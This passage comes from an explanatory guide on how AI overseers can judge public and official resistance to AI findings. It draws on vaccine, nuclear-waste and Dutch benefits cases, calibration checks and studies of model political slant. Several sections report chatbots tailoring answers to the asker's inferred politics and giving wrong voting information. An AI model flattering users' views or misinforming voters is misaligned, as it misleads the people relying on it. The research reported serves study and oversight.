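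The table gives estimates for typical members of two groups. Scores run from 1 to 4, and a higher score means a person saw more risk and less benefit in the vaccine.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, with each group's own kind of expert on its usual side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
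| Both arguments, with experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Both arguments, with each group's own kind of expert on the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Reading both arguments made both groups more worried, but it raised the hierarchical individualists' score by 0.71 points and the egalitarian communitarians' by only 0.30. An overseer may still owe the public both sides of a question, but should not expect a balanced summary to reduce disagreement.

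The authors' apparent values also made a large difference. The gap was widest when people saw an expert like themselves defending the position they already favoured, and it almost vanished when that expert defended the opposite one. These estimates come from a statistical model and describe the most extreme pairings. The researchers ran the part with named authors four months after the rest, so comparisons among the last three rows are safer than comparisons with the first two.

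Kahan and colleagues advise against staging debates in which experts take unexpected sides. They think organisers could rarely control who says what, and that people who suspected manipulation would trust the message less. Perry's support for the vaccine might have reassured conservatives had they not learned of Merck's donations. The experiment is more useful to an overseer sorting findings as a warning that the public will notice who supports a claim, even if the claim has no political content.

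The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that includes Kahan, wrote that a stigma still discouraged states from requiring the HPV vaccine and parents from accepting it about ten years after the political fight over it had died down. Other childhood vaccines remained largely outside party politics. In 2013 Kahan reported that vaccination coverage for measles, whooping cough and polio had stayed at or above 90% for over a decade. He warned commentators that grouping doubt about vaccines with partisan doubt about evolution or climate change might create the division they complained of.

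That division has since appeared. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 63% of Democrats and Democratic leaners said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children, compared with 26% of Republicans and Republican leaners. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In December their replacements voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC removed the hepatitis B vaccine from the list it recommended for every child but kept the HPV vaccine on it.

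Supporters of the change pointed to Denmark, which vaccinates only babies at higher risk. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the hepatitis B vaccine for all children. By then, several Democratic-led states on the Pacific coast had formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice, while Florida's Republican administration had announced plans to end school vaccine requirements. Official sources would once have given parents the same advice, but now the advice could depend on which party governed them.

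An AI system that recommended hepatitis B vaccination for every newborn would probably have drawn little objection in 2013, but in 2026 the same recommendation would contradict a federal health agency in a partisan dispute. An overseer therefore has to review regularly which findings people are likely to resist, including findings on subjects that have been uncontroversial for decades.

### Nuclear power and Yucca Mountain

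People on the left have been more worried about nuclear power. In Kahan and colleagues' 2010 survey on science knowledge, egalitarian communitarians again rated the risks higher than hierarchical individualists did. In both groups, people who scored well on the science and number questions were less worried. In the researchers' model, fairly high scorers rated the risks about 2.2 points lower than fairly low scorers among hierarchical individualists, but only about 1.1 points lower among egalitarian communitarians. If nuclear power is as safe as most specialists think, knowledge brought egalitarian communitarians closer to the truth, but only half as far as it brought hierarchical individualists.

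The gap between the groups was still smaller than on climate change, at about 1.5 points among low scorers and 2.6 among high scorers. Much of the resistance to nuclear power comes instead from how people perceive its risks, which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying in the 1970s. They asked experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a business club to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine scales. All four groups placed nuclear power at or near the worst end of almost every scale. They saw its risks as imposed on people, poorly understood, hard to control, potentially catastrophic and a source of dread.

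The groups described nuclear power in similar terms but disagreed about how dangerous it was overall. The students and the League members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths fairly closely, while the others gave more weight to qualities such as dread. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a person can reasonably object more to a danger that others impose, or one that might ruin a whole region, than to a familiar danger that kills as many people on average. An AI system does not answer that objection by reporting that a technology causes few deaths.

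Slovic also argued that people lose trust more quickly than they gain it. A leak at a nuclear plant is a definite event that newspapers can report, but a year without a leak is hardly news. Bad news can also deserve more weight. Suppose a badly run plant has a leak in one year out of ten and a well-run plant in one year out of a hundred. A leak is then ten times as likely if the plant is badly run, so it has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of bad management. A year without a leak has a probability of 99% at a well-run plant and 90% at a badly run one, which gives a ratio of only 1.1 in favour of good management:

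Leak: 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Year without a leak: 99% ÷ 90% = 1.1

Ratios from separate years multiply, and 1.1 to the 24th power is roughly 10, so it takes about 24 years without a leak to cancel the effect of one leak. A member of the public who is still suspicious after a decade of safe operation may therefore be reasoning well.

In two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. So good news alone may not restore trust, even when it is accurate.

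The American government met dread and distrust when it tried to store nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress chose in 1987 as the only site for further study. Some experts thought the risk trivial. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, quote one who thought the technical problems were "embarrassingly easy" to solve and the political ones impossible. In June 1989 Nevada's legislature made it illegal to store high-level radioactive waste in the state, and the attorney general then concluded that Nevada had in effect vetoed the site. Slovic, Layman and Flynn, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, write that the governor told state agencies to disregard the federal Department of Energy's applications for environmental permits.

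According to Slovic and colleagues, the opposition to Yucca Mountain puzzled and frustrated officials and nuclear experts, many of whom blamed irrationality and ignorance. Slovic and colleagues thought history explained it better. People had associated radioactivity with fear since its discovery, nuclear weapons had given them real cause for fear, and the government had mishandled radioactive waste at its weapons plants, which were the Department of Energy's responsibility. The department's poor record was a good reason to discount its assurances about Yucca Mountain, though it did not prove that the site was unsafe.

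Slovic and his colleagues recommended postponing a permanent site and keeping the waste in dry casks at the power plants while the government dealt with the social and political issues. Congress instead approved the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, overriding Nevada's objections. Nevada politicians of both parties continued to oppose it, the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the site never received any waste. An overseer who looked only for partisan conflict would have missed this opposition because it crossed party lines.

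Americans' support for nuclear power has since grown. The Pew Research Center found that 43% of American adults favoured building more nuclear plants in 2020 and 59% did in 2025. Support rose among both Democrats and Republicans, but Republicans remained clearly more favourable, so the poll is better evidence that opposition can fade than that a partisan gap can close. Some people on the left may have changed their minds because they now see nuclear power as a remedy for climate change, which would fit the geoengineering result. Concern about energy supplies may explain as much of the change. People who favour more plants may still refuse a waste store near their homes.

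### A checklist of warning signs

An overseer can turn these cases into questions to ask before releasing an AI system's finding. The table applies these questions to three invented examples. A hospital's system finds that doctors should change their usual antibiotic for bladder infections because local bacteria have become resistant to it. A state education department's system finds that screening all twelve-year-olds for depression would prevent some suicides. An energy regulator's system finds that an underground store for nuclear waste would add almost nothing to the local cancer risk.

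| Warning sign | New antibiotic | Depression screening | Nuclear waste store |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can guess a stranger's politics from whether he accepts the finding | No | Slightly | To some extent |
| The finding suggests a policy that offends some group's values | No | Yes, if screening is compulsory | Yes, for opponents of nuclear power |
| Its best-known supporters belong to one side | No | Depends on who announces it | Probably |
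| People will first hear of it from politicians or partisan media | No, from their doctor | Depends on how the state proceeds | Very likely |
| It concerns a danger that people dread and cannot control | No | No | Yes |
| The organisation behind it has a record of failure or concealment | Check the hospital | Check the department | Check the regulator and the operator |
| The people who would bear the risk have no say | No, patients can refuse | Yes, unless parents can refuse | Yes, unless the community can refuse |

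The hospital can release its finding as usual, as long as its record is sound. The depression finding resembles the HPV vaccine before Merck's campaign, because a dispute is possible but the department can still influence whether it starts. The department could let family doctors explain the screening and allow parents to refuse, rather than begin with a bill in the legislature. But a slower introduction can also do harm. The HPV vaccine does not help people who have already caught the virus, so some girls would have lost its protection if Merck had waited three years. The department would have to weigh a similar loss against the chance of avoiding a lasting dispute.

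The nuclear waste finding shows almost every sign that people will resist it, and these signs call for different responses. Support from environmentalists might make the finding less threatening to people on the left, but it would do little to reassure residents who distrust the operator or object to having no choice. Those residents may want independent inspections and a right to refuse. The handgun report in the first example would mainly show the partisan signs, and the overseer could predict from the system's answer which party would object.

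Overseers may misjudge the signs if they all share an outlook, because a policy that offends another group may look harmless to them. Before their experiment, the HPV researchers showed people the invented professors' photographs and book titles and asked them to guess each man's values. An overseer could similarly describe a finding to a small, politically mixed group and ask what sort of person would accept it. If most name the same party, the finding already has a partisan meaning.

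No one has tested whether this checklist predicts resistance. It comes from US disputes whose outcomes are known, and the same signs might be present in many cases that caused no trouble. It is therefore safer to treat each sign as a reason to prepare further than to add the signs into a score. The signs also do not show whether a finding is correct. If officials used them to decide what to publish, they could suppress any finding that embarrassed their own side by calling it divisive.

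The comparison with AI is weakest in how people judge the source of a finding. People in the HPV experiment judged individual experts, whose apparent values they could compare with their own. People may instead judge an AI system by the company that made it or by what others say about its politics, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. If a system acquired a partisan reputation, some patients might resist even its advice on antibiotics, and a checklist that examines one finding at a time would not predict this.

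An AI system may also issue thousands of findings a day, too many to examine individually. An overseer would have to sort most of them by subject, and would miss some that people will resist. In 2005, for example, a routine list of divisive subjects would probably have included abortion and gun control but not vaccines against cancer. Many AI findings will also lack the decades of independent research that support the main conclusions about climate change. People who doubt a new finding may have only the system's record to judge it by, and their caution may be reasonable even when the finding shows every warning sign of partisan resistance.

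## Checking that the AI is right before blaming those who reject it

An overseer has to confirm that an AI finding was right before accusing a reviewer of rejecting it out of group loyalty. The charge also fails if the system gave a slanted account of the evidence. It fails too if the dispute was about values, because a reviewer can weigh the evidence fairly and still want a different policy. An overseer who agrees with the system will be tempted to skip these checks.

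### Separating facts, predictions and values

Suppose the justice department's system expands its answer on the handgun ban into a short report. According to the report, the ban reduced violent crime, repealing it would lead to about 400 more assaults next year, and the legislature should therefore keep it. Crime records provide evidence about whether the ban worked. Next year's figures could test the prediction about assaults, but only if the legislature repeals the ban. No figures can settle whether to keep the ban, because that depends on how much the freedom to carry a gun is worth compared with the assaults. An official can accept everything in the report about crime and still favour repeal without misjudging any evidence.

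The overseer should break a report into single claims and label each as factual, predictive or a matter of value before reviewers see it. Claims that mix these categories need rewriting first. If an energy regulator's system calls a nuclear waste store "safe", the word combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers can check an estimate that the store would cause fewer than one extra case of cancer per century, and argue separately about whether residents should have to accept that risk.

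Andrew Hall of Stanford argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that AI systems should make the same distinction. On questions of values they should set out the main perspectives and trade-offs, but where the evidence is overwhelming they should state the answer. Google's Gemini failed to do this in February 2024, when a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more and it replied that each person must decide. Hall concedes that it is very hard to say when evidence is settled. People with different politics will probably disagree about when it is, so the overseer should have people from more than one camp do the labelling. If they cannot agree that a claim is factual, a reviewer's rejection of it is poor evidence of bias.

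### Choosing a standard of truth in advance

For each factual claim, the overseer should write down what would count as a correct answer before seeing the system's answer. For the handgun ban, that means naming the crimes, the years, the states to compare and the source of the figures. An overseer who waits can find a study that supports the answer they prefer, much as the students who read about the death penalty gave higher ratings to whichever research method supported their side.

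Voting rules are an unusually clear standard for checking an AI's answers because election offices publish them. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on common voter questions. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

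Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) also describes significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. Schaul and Duncan (2026) ran a separate test for the Washington Post, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, and collected more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

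Someone who refused to believe a chatbot about a registration deadline would often have been right. Error rates also differ so much between products that an overseer cannot rely on another system's rate, or on the same system's rate on another subject.

Many disputed claims have no official answer to check against, but an overseer can still test them. One way is to ask for forecasts that events will later settle. The department might ask both the system and the sceptical official how likely it is that the state will record more than 10,000 assaults next year. Suppose the system answers 80% and the official 30%. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, so that lower scores are better:

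| | System (80%) | Official (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 assaults | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 |
| 10,000 or fewer | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |

One result proves little, so the department would average the scores over dozens of forecasts. A good average would still not prove that the ban reduced crime, since a forecaster can predict crime well without knowing what causes it. The most useful forecasts are the ones believers and sceptics should disagree on. For example, if the ban works, assaults should fall further in counties where the police enforce it.

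Another way to check is independent replication, in which a second team answers the same question without seeing the system's answer, preferably with different data. If two systems are each right nine times in ten, a yes from one has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a yes from both has a ratio of 81 if they make their mistakes independently. If the second system shares all the first one's mistakes because it learned from the same sources, its yes adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 9. For the same reason, running the same system twice or buying a second product built on the same model is not independent replication.

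The department could also convene a panel of criminologists, split evenly between public supporters and public opponents of such bans. The overseer should choose them by qualifications set in advance, so that nobody unqualified gets a seat merely for holding the opposite view. Before seeing any results, the panelists would agree on the data and method, and each would write down what result would change their mind. If they then agreed on the answer, that would be strong evidence, because some of them would have had to accept an unwelcome conclusion. If the panel remains split, the claim is unsettled and the overseer has no basis for treating rejection of it as an error.

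### Measuring accuracy and calibration on each side

An AI system can be accurate overall and still be unreliable on findings that favour one party. Its stated confidence can also be misleading. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it calls 90% likely are true. The figures below are an invented example covering 400 findings that the overseer has since been able to check.

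| Stated confidence | Findings that suit the left | Findings that suit the right | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 of 100 true | 70 of 100 true | 120 of 200 true (60%) |
| 90% | 82 of 100 true | 98 of 100 true | 180 of 200 true (90%) |

The system is overconfident when a finding suits the left and underconfident when one suits the right, although it looks perfectly calibrated in the last column. A conservative who takes its 90% claims less seriously when they favour the left is right to do so. With 82 true findings for every 18 false ones, the odds that such a claim is true are about 4.6 to 1, not the 9 to 1 that the system's confidence implies. If the two middle columns were reversed, a progressive would have the same reason to distrust claims that favour the right.

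The overseer needs a fair number of findings in each cell of the table. If the true rate were 90%, the count among 100 findings would typically vary by about 3 by chance, so a shortfall of 8 would be hard to explain by chance alone. Among 20 findings, the rate would typically vary by almost 7 percentage points, so a shortfall of 8 percentage points would mean little. Good calibration is also not enough by itself. A system that gave every claim a 50% probability would be well calibrated if half the claims were true, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which ones were true.

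AI systems may treat political parties differently mainly when information is poor. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of how language models pass on political information, reports that models handled German parties almost equally under good conditions, with scores of 94% to 99%. When information was vague, contradictory or missing, average gaps between parties grew to 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen, a Chinese model. The gaps came mostly from poor calibration and unfaithfulness to sources, and hardly at all from open partiality. In the worst case, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties. An overseer who tests a system only on well-documented questions would probably miss such gaps.

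### Looking for what the system left out

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose the system correctly writes that assaults fell by 8% after the handgun ban but omits that they fell by 7% in similar states without one. A reader would think the ban far more effective than the evidence suggests. To catch this, the overseer can ask experts on each side to list the facts a fair answer must include, before they see the report. The overseer then counts how many facts from each list appear in the report.

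Omissions may also depend on who is asking. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers describe how 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts. Each participant asked every question twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the participant's own party. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and its sources and tone barely changed, so the lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

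Personalisation changed the slant by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, and the results are preliminary and rely on two AI models as judges. But an auditor who tests a chatbot from a new account would not see this effect, and two officials who consult it from their own accounts might argue over answers that differ. The department should switch memory off or keep the exact answer each official received.

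### How far language models lean politically

In the largest study of political slant in language models, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans in 2025 to judge answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. Hall writes that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer, the public rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the furthest left.

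Hall defends asking the public about slant by arguing that companies should not grade themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies that used their own models to judge their models' politics, and he found that such ratings often differ from what Americans perceive. But public perception is not a test of truth either, so an overseer cannot use it to determine whether an answer that looks slanted is false.

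Later results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The Decoder reports that most of the six models in a 2026 Washington Post test leaned left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Without that limit and the Post's other style instructions, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that gave only left-wing arguments fell from about 80% to 34%.

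In October 2026 another group of researchers ordered models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A year earlier, Grok had looked like the most left-wing model, so a model's slant score may not apply to a new version or a different task.

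Whether an AI's answers look politically biased also depends on the country, since an answer that looks left-wing in Texas may be unremarkable in Stockholm. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

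Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%, partly because it had less room to rise. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Some of the measured slant may therefore be sycophancy, meaning that the models are telling an imagined left-leaning researcher what that researcher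 wants to hear.

The slant is still real, since many users will also ask without stating their politics. But it isn't fixed, so an overseer cannot simply look it up. The useful figure comes from asking the department's own questions, worded as its staff word them, in the version of the system they use.

### Why slant and inaccuracy are different

US federal rules now ask for neutral AI systems, but a slant score is not a reliable measure of factual error, because most slant tests use questions with no correct answer. A model that always argues for abolishing the death penalty, for example, is slanted without having made a factual mistake. A model can also be wrong without favouring a side, as when it gives every voter the wrong registration deadline or calls the evidence on a well-tested vaccine evenly balanced.

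*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes two fact-checking bots, one designed to lean left and the other right. Both labelled most news headlines correctly. The right-leaning bot identified 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones, and was slightly less accurate than the left-leaning one. The difference partly reflected the websites each bot could consult, so it does not show that one outlook is generally more accurate. A conservative who rejected the left-leaning bot's verdicts because of its politics would usually have rejected correct ones.

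Some people suspect that the slant is a by-product of accuracy. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train an AI system to produce high-scoring ones. Developers usually train reward models on human ratings, but Fulay and colleagues trained theirs to prefer true statements to false ones, on subjects such as science and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. In 11 of 12 cases they gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

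The reward models preferred right-wing statements on taxation and the death penalty, and many political statements express values that no fact could make true, so the models' left-wing lean does not show that the facts favour the left. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true statements resembled left-wing ones in style, but this similarity explained little of the lean except in one set of AI-written statements. They did not find the cause, and they used small models that are now old.

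Further training can also change a model's political leanings for reasons unrelated to truth. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training on a small additional set of examples often changed models' scores on a popular political quiz, whatever the examples were about. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers that were factually defensible but leaned left or right. The model then shifted the same way on crime, the environment and cultural taste. A developer can therefore tilt a system in either direction without teaching it anything plainly false, by choosing which defensible answers to train it on. An official who learns that a system is slanted has reason to check its findings on that subject, especially for omissions, but not yet to call them false.

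### When a group may be right to resist the evidence

According to a philosophical defence of identity-protective reasoning published in 2025, group loyalty can bring people closer to the truth as well as make them reason worse. Part of the argument is that communities benefit from some stubbornness. Doctors once ridiculed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren for proposing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, because the evidence then suggested that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid. If everyone had followed that evidence, the correct theory might have been abandoned. Groups that hold on to different views can keep such ideas under consideration, provided that they share evidence and change their minds when it becomes strong enough.

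The bolder part of the case concerns marginalized groups. Powerful people influence which questions researchers ask and whose testimony counts, so the available evidence may make a marginalized group look systematically worse than it is. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was extremely dangerous for women. Women could not enter races, so few people saw evidence to the contrary. A woman who found fault with the experts' case because she resented what it implied about women would have been closer to the truth than one who deferred to them. On this view, she is entitled to her bias because it partly cancels the bias in the evidence.

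An obvious reply is that she would do better still to notice that the evidence is skewed and discount it accordingly. If doctors would have called running dangerous whether or not it was, their verdict had a likelihood ratio near 1, and she could ignore it without needing loyalty to women as a reason. According to the defence, most people lack the time and training to work this out, and thoroughly skewed evidence may contain no sign of the skew. This is plausible for the woman, but much less so for an AI overseer, who can order an audit and demand the underlying data.

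A more serious difficulty is that people cannot tell from their loyalty to a group how much to discount the evidence. The wish to protect a group is just as strong when the evidence is sound, so it will sometimes correct a distortion and sometimes create one. People are also poor judges of whether they are in the situation that the defence describes. Conspiracy theorists, for example, are convinced that powerful interests have rigged the evidence against them. Even on the defence's own terms, people can misapply it and cannot use it to guide their own reasoning. An overseer can therefore use it to explain afterwards why a group was right to resist, but not to decide which objections to uphold.

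A group's resistance to a finding deserves investigation when the finding reflects badly on the group and rests on data from institutions that have treated it unfairly. Suppose an AI system concludes from arrest records that residents of a poor district commit more drug offences than other people, but the police search those residents far more often. Their objection would justify setting the finding aside until someone has tested it on data that do not depend on police searches, such as anonymous surveys. If the finding passes that test, loyalty to the group is no longer a good reason to reject it.

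### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials relied too heavily on a system that people had good reason to distrust. From 2013 the tax authority used an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. The algorithm treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International, the officials reviewing an application received no explanation of its score.

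The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious negligence. It demanded large repayments, sometimes for mistakes as small as a missing signature, and drove many families into debt. The highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Human decisions and a severe law caused much of the harm, and officials also pursued groups of parents without using the algorithm, so the software was not solely to blame.

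A high score should have counted for less against some parents, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 2% of applicants in every group are dishonest. Among Dutch nationals, the algorithm flags 60% of dishonest applicants and 5% of honest ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 12. Because the algorithm adds points for foreign nationality, it flags 70% of dishonest foreign nationals but also 35% of honest ones, a ratio of only 2. A flag then raises the probability of dishonesty from 2% to about 20% for a Dutch national, but only to about 4% for a foreign one. An official who treated all flags alike would suspect many foreign parents with little reason.

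A parent from an immigrant community who dismissed the accusations out of loyalty to neighbours would often have been right, as the philosophical defence predicts. But officials could have discovered the problem without such loyalty by comparing error rates among Dutch and foreign applicants, as long as they did not use the authority's own rulings to decide what counted as an error. Those rulings treated trivial mistakes as serious, and officials looked hardest at the people the algorithm had flagged, so checking the algorithm against the rulings would have made it look more accurate than it was.

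People can have good reason to distrust an AI system even when its predictions are accurate. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a certified system to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. A customer may reasonably object that the insurer profits from overestimating the risk, or that no machine should make such a decision. The insurer could answer the first objection with an independent test of accuracy, but the second is about values, and a customer can hold it while accepting that the predictions are accurate.

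### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

Reviewers may not notice for themselves that an AI system is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer tricky questions about science, logic and probability, discuss some of them with an AI assistant, and then change their answers if they wished. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistants 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48%.

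Recognising that an assistant is unreliable may not be enough either. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback after every conversation, and those with an assistant that was always wrong rated it as often incorrect. On a final question, they still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The researchers had chosen that question because the students were unsure of their answers, and nobody's group had a stake in it. Professional reviewers who know their subject might be better at resisting bad advice, and partisans might resist it when it goes against their side but accept it when it favours them.

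Reviewers' acceptance of an AI system is weak evidence that it is right. An overseer who investigates only rejections will find the reviewers who rejected correct findings but miss those who accepted incorrect ones. The department should check a random sample of accepted findings against the same standard of truth as rejected ones, and tell reviewers promptly which were wrong.

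## Choosing who may override an AI finding, and what they must do to override it

Career officials and specialists are probably safer judges of an AI system's factual findings than politicians. In experiments, politicians have shown a large bias, while career officials have shown little or none. Requiring the politicians to give reasons, which looks like an obvious safeguard, made them more biased. An overseer therefore has to decide who may set a finding aside and what that person must do first. This decision affects more people as officials consult AI more often. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*).

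### Politicians

In late 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to interpret figures about public services. Danish councils regularly decide whether to hire private companies for work such as elder care, and political parties have argued about this for decades. In one experiment, 889 councillors first said how strongly they preferred public or private provision. They then saw a table showing how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two suppliers of elder care, and were asked to choose the supplier that performed better. One had satisfied 83% of its users and the other 75%, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves.

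The councillors' preferences had no clear effect on their answers when the table called the suppliers A and B, but had a large effect when it called them municipal and private. The researchers estimated that councillors whom the result suited most had a 92% chance of reading the table correctly, compared with 57% for those whom it suited least. The gap was wider among 2,109 Danish citizens who later did the same task, though the difference between citizens and councillors could be due to chance.

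The researchers told some participants beforehand that they would have to write up to three lines defending their answer, which they could use in a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. Earlier research on ordinary people had suggested that this requirement would make participants more careful and less biased. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

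| | Result suits the reader most | Result suits the reader least | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, reasons required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Citizens, no reasons required | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Citizens, reasons required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

The citizens' improvement might be due to chance, but the councillors' decline probably is not. Reduced effort does not explain the decline either. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors compared two schools by opening boxes of information on a screen, and those who had to write reasons spent 21% longer reading the contents. They apparently used some of the extra effort to defend what they already thought.

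The researchers suggest that this comes from the job. Voters and colleagues expect consistent views from politicians and punish those who change their minds, so a politician who has to give reasons prepares to defend a position. Alternatively, people who care strongly about politics may be more likely both to run for office and to react this way. But among the citizens, those most interested in politics improved the most when they had to give reasons.

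Experience in office seemed to matter too. Councillors with at least five years in office were more biased when they had to give reasons, but those first elected a year earlier, 39% of the sample, were not. The experienced councillors also changed their arguments to suit the result. They tended to cite user satisfaction when they liked the figures, and wrote more often about local conditions, such as fairness or staff training, when they disliked them. New councillors and citizens argued in much the same way whichever supplier the figures favoured.

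The researchers did not design the study to compare new and experienced councillors, and the two groups may have differed from the start, since the experienced ones had all won re-election. The task was also quick and hypothetical, and wrong answers harmed nobody. The largest gaps are estimates for people with the most extreme preferences, so a typical councillor would show a smaller gap. The wording may also have mattered, because the researchers asked participants what they would emphasise "to persuade the other person" that they were right, which invites advocacy. A form that had them state the weakest point in their own case might have had a different effect.

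Giving politicians more evidence does not seem to help either. In another experiment from late 2014, 954 Danish councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries. Each saw figures for one, three or five types of injury, and the same provider did better on every type by about eight percentage points. The researchers expected more figures to make the conclusion harder to resist. But when the private provider was better, the gap between councillors who most liked the result and those who most disliked it grew from 28 points to 50 with more figures. The gap grew by about as much when the public provider was better, though that increase could be due to chance.

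Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, whose accuracy rose from about 77% to 92%. Those who disliked it did about as badly with five sets of figures as with one. The researchers could not say why, but perhaps the councillors had more information than they could absorb and picked out what suited them. An overseer who responds to politicians' doubts with a longer report may therefore reassure only those who already agreed. Citizens showed no clear change when given more figures.

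The same councillors also read tables about schools and road maintenance. They showed some bias even about roads, where there is less party conflict and a sample of citizens showed no bias. This difference between the groups could also be due to chance, but politicians may resist findings on a subject even when the warning signs for public resistance are absent. The two sets of results do not fully confirm each other, because the researchers invited the same councillors at about the same time.

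### Civil servants

Career officials did much better on similar tables. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, tested 438 policy officials in Belgium's Flemish government. The officials were wrong about 11% of the time when the suppliers were not labelled public or private. With labels, they were wrong 10.8% of the time when the private supplier was better and 5.5% when the public one was, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that officials' preferences for public or private provision distorted their answers.

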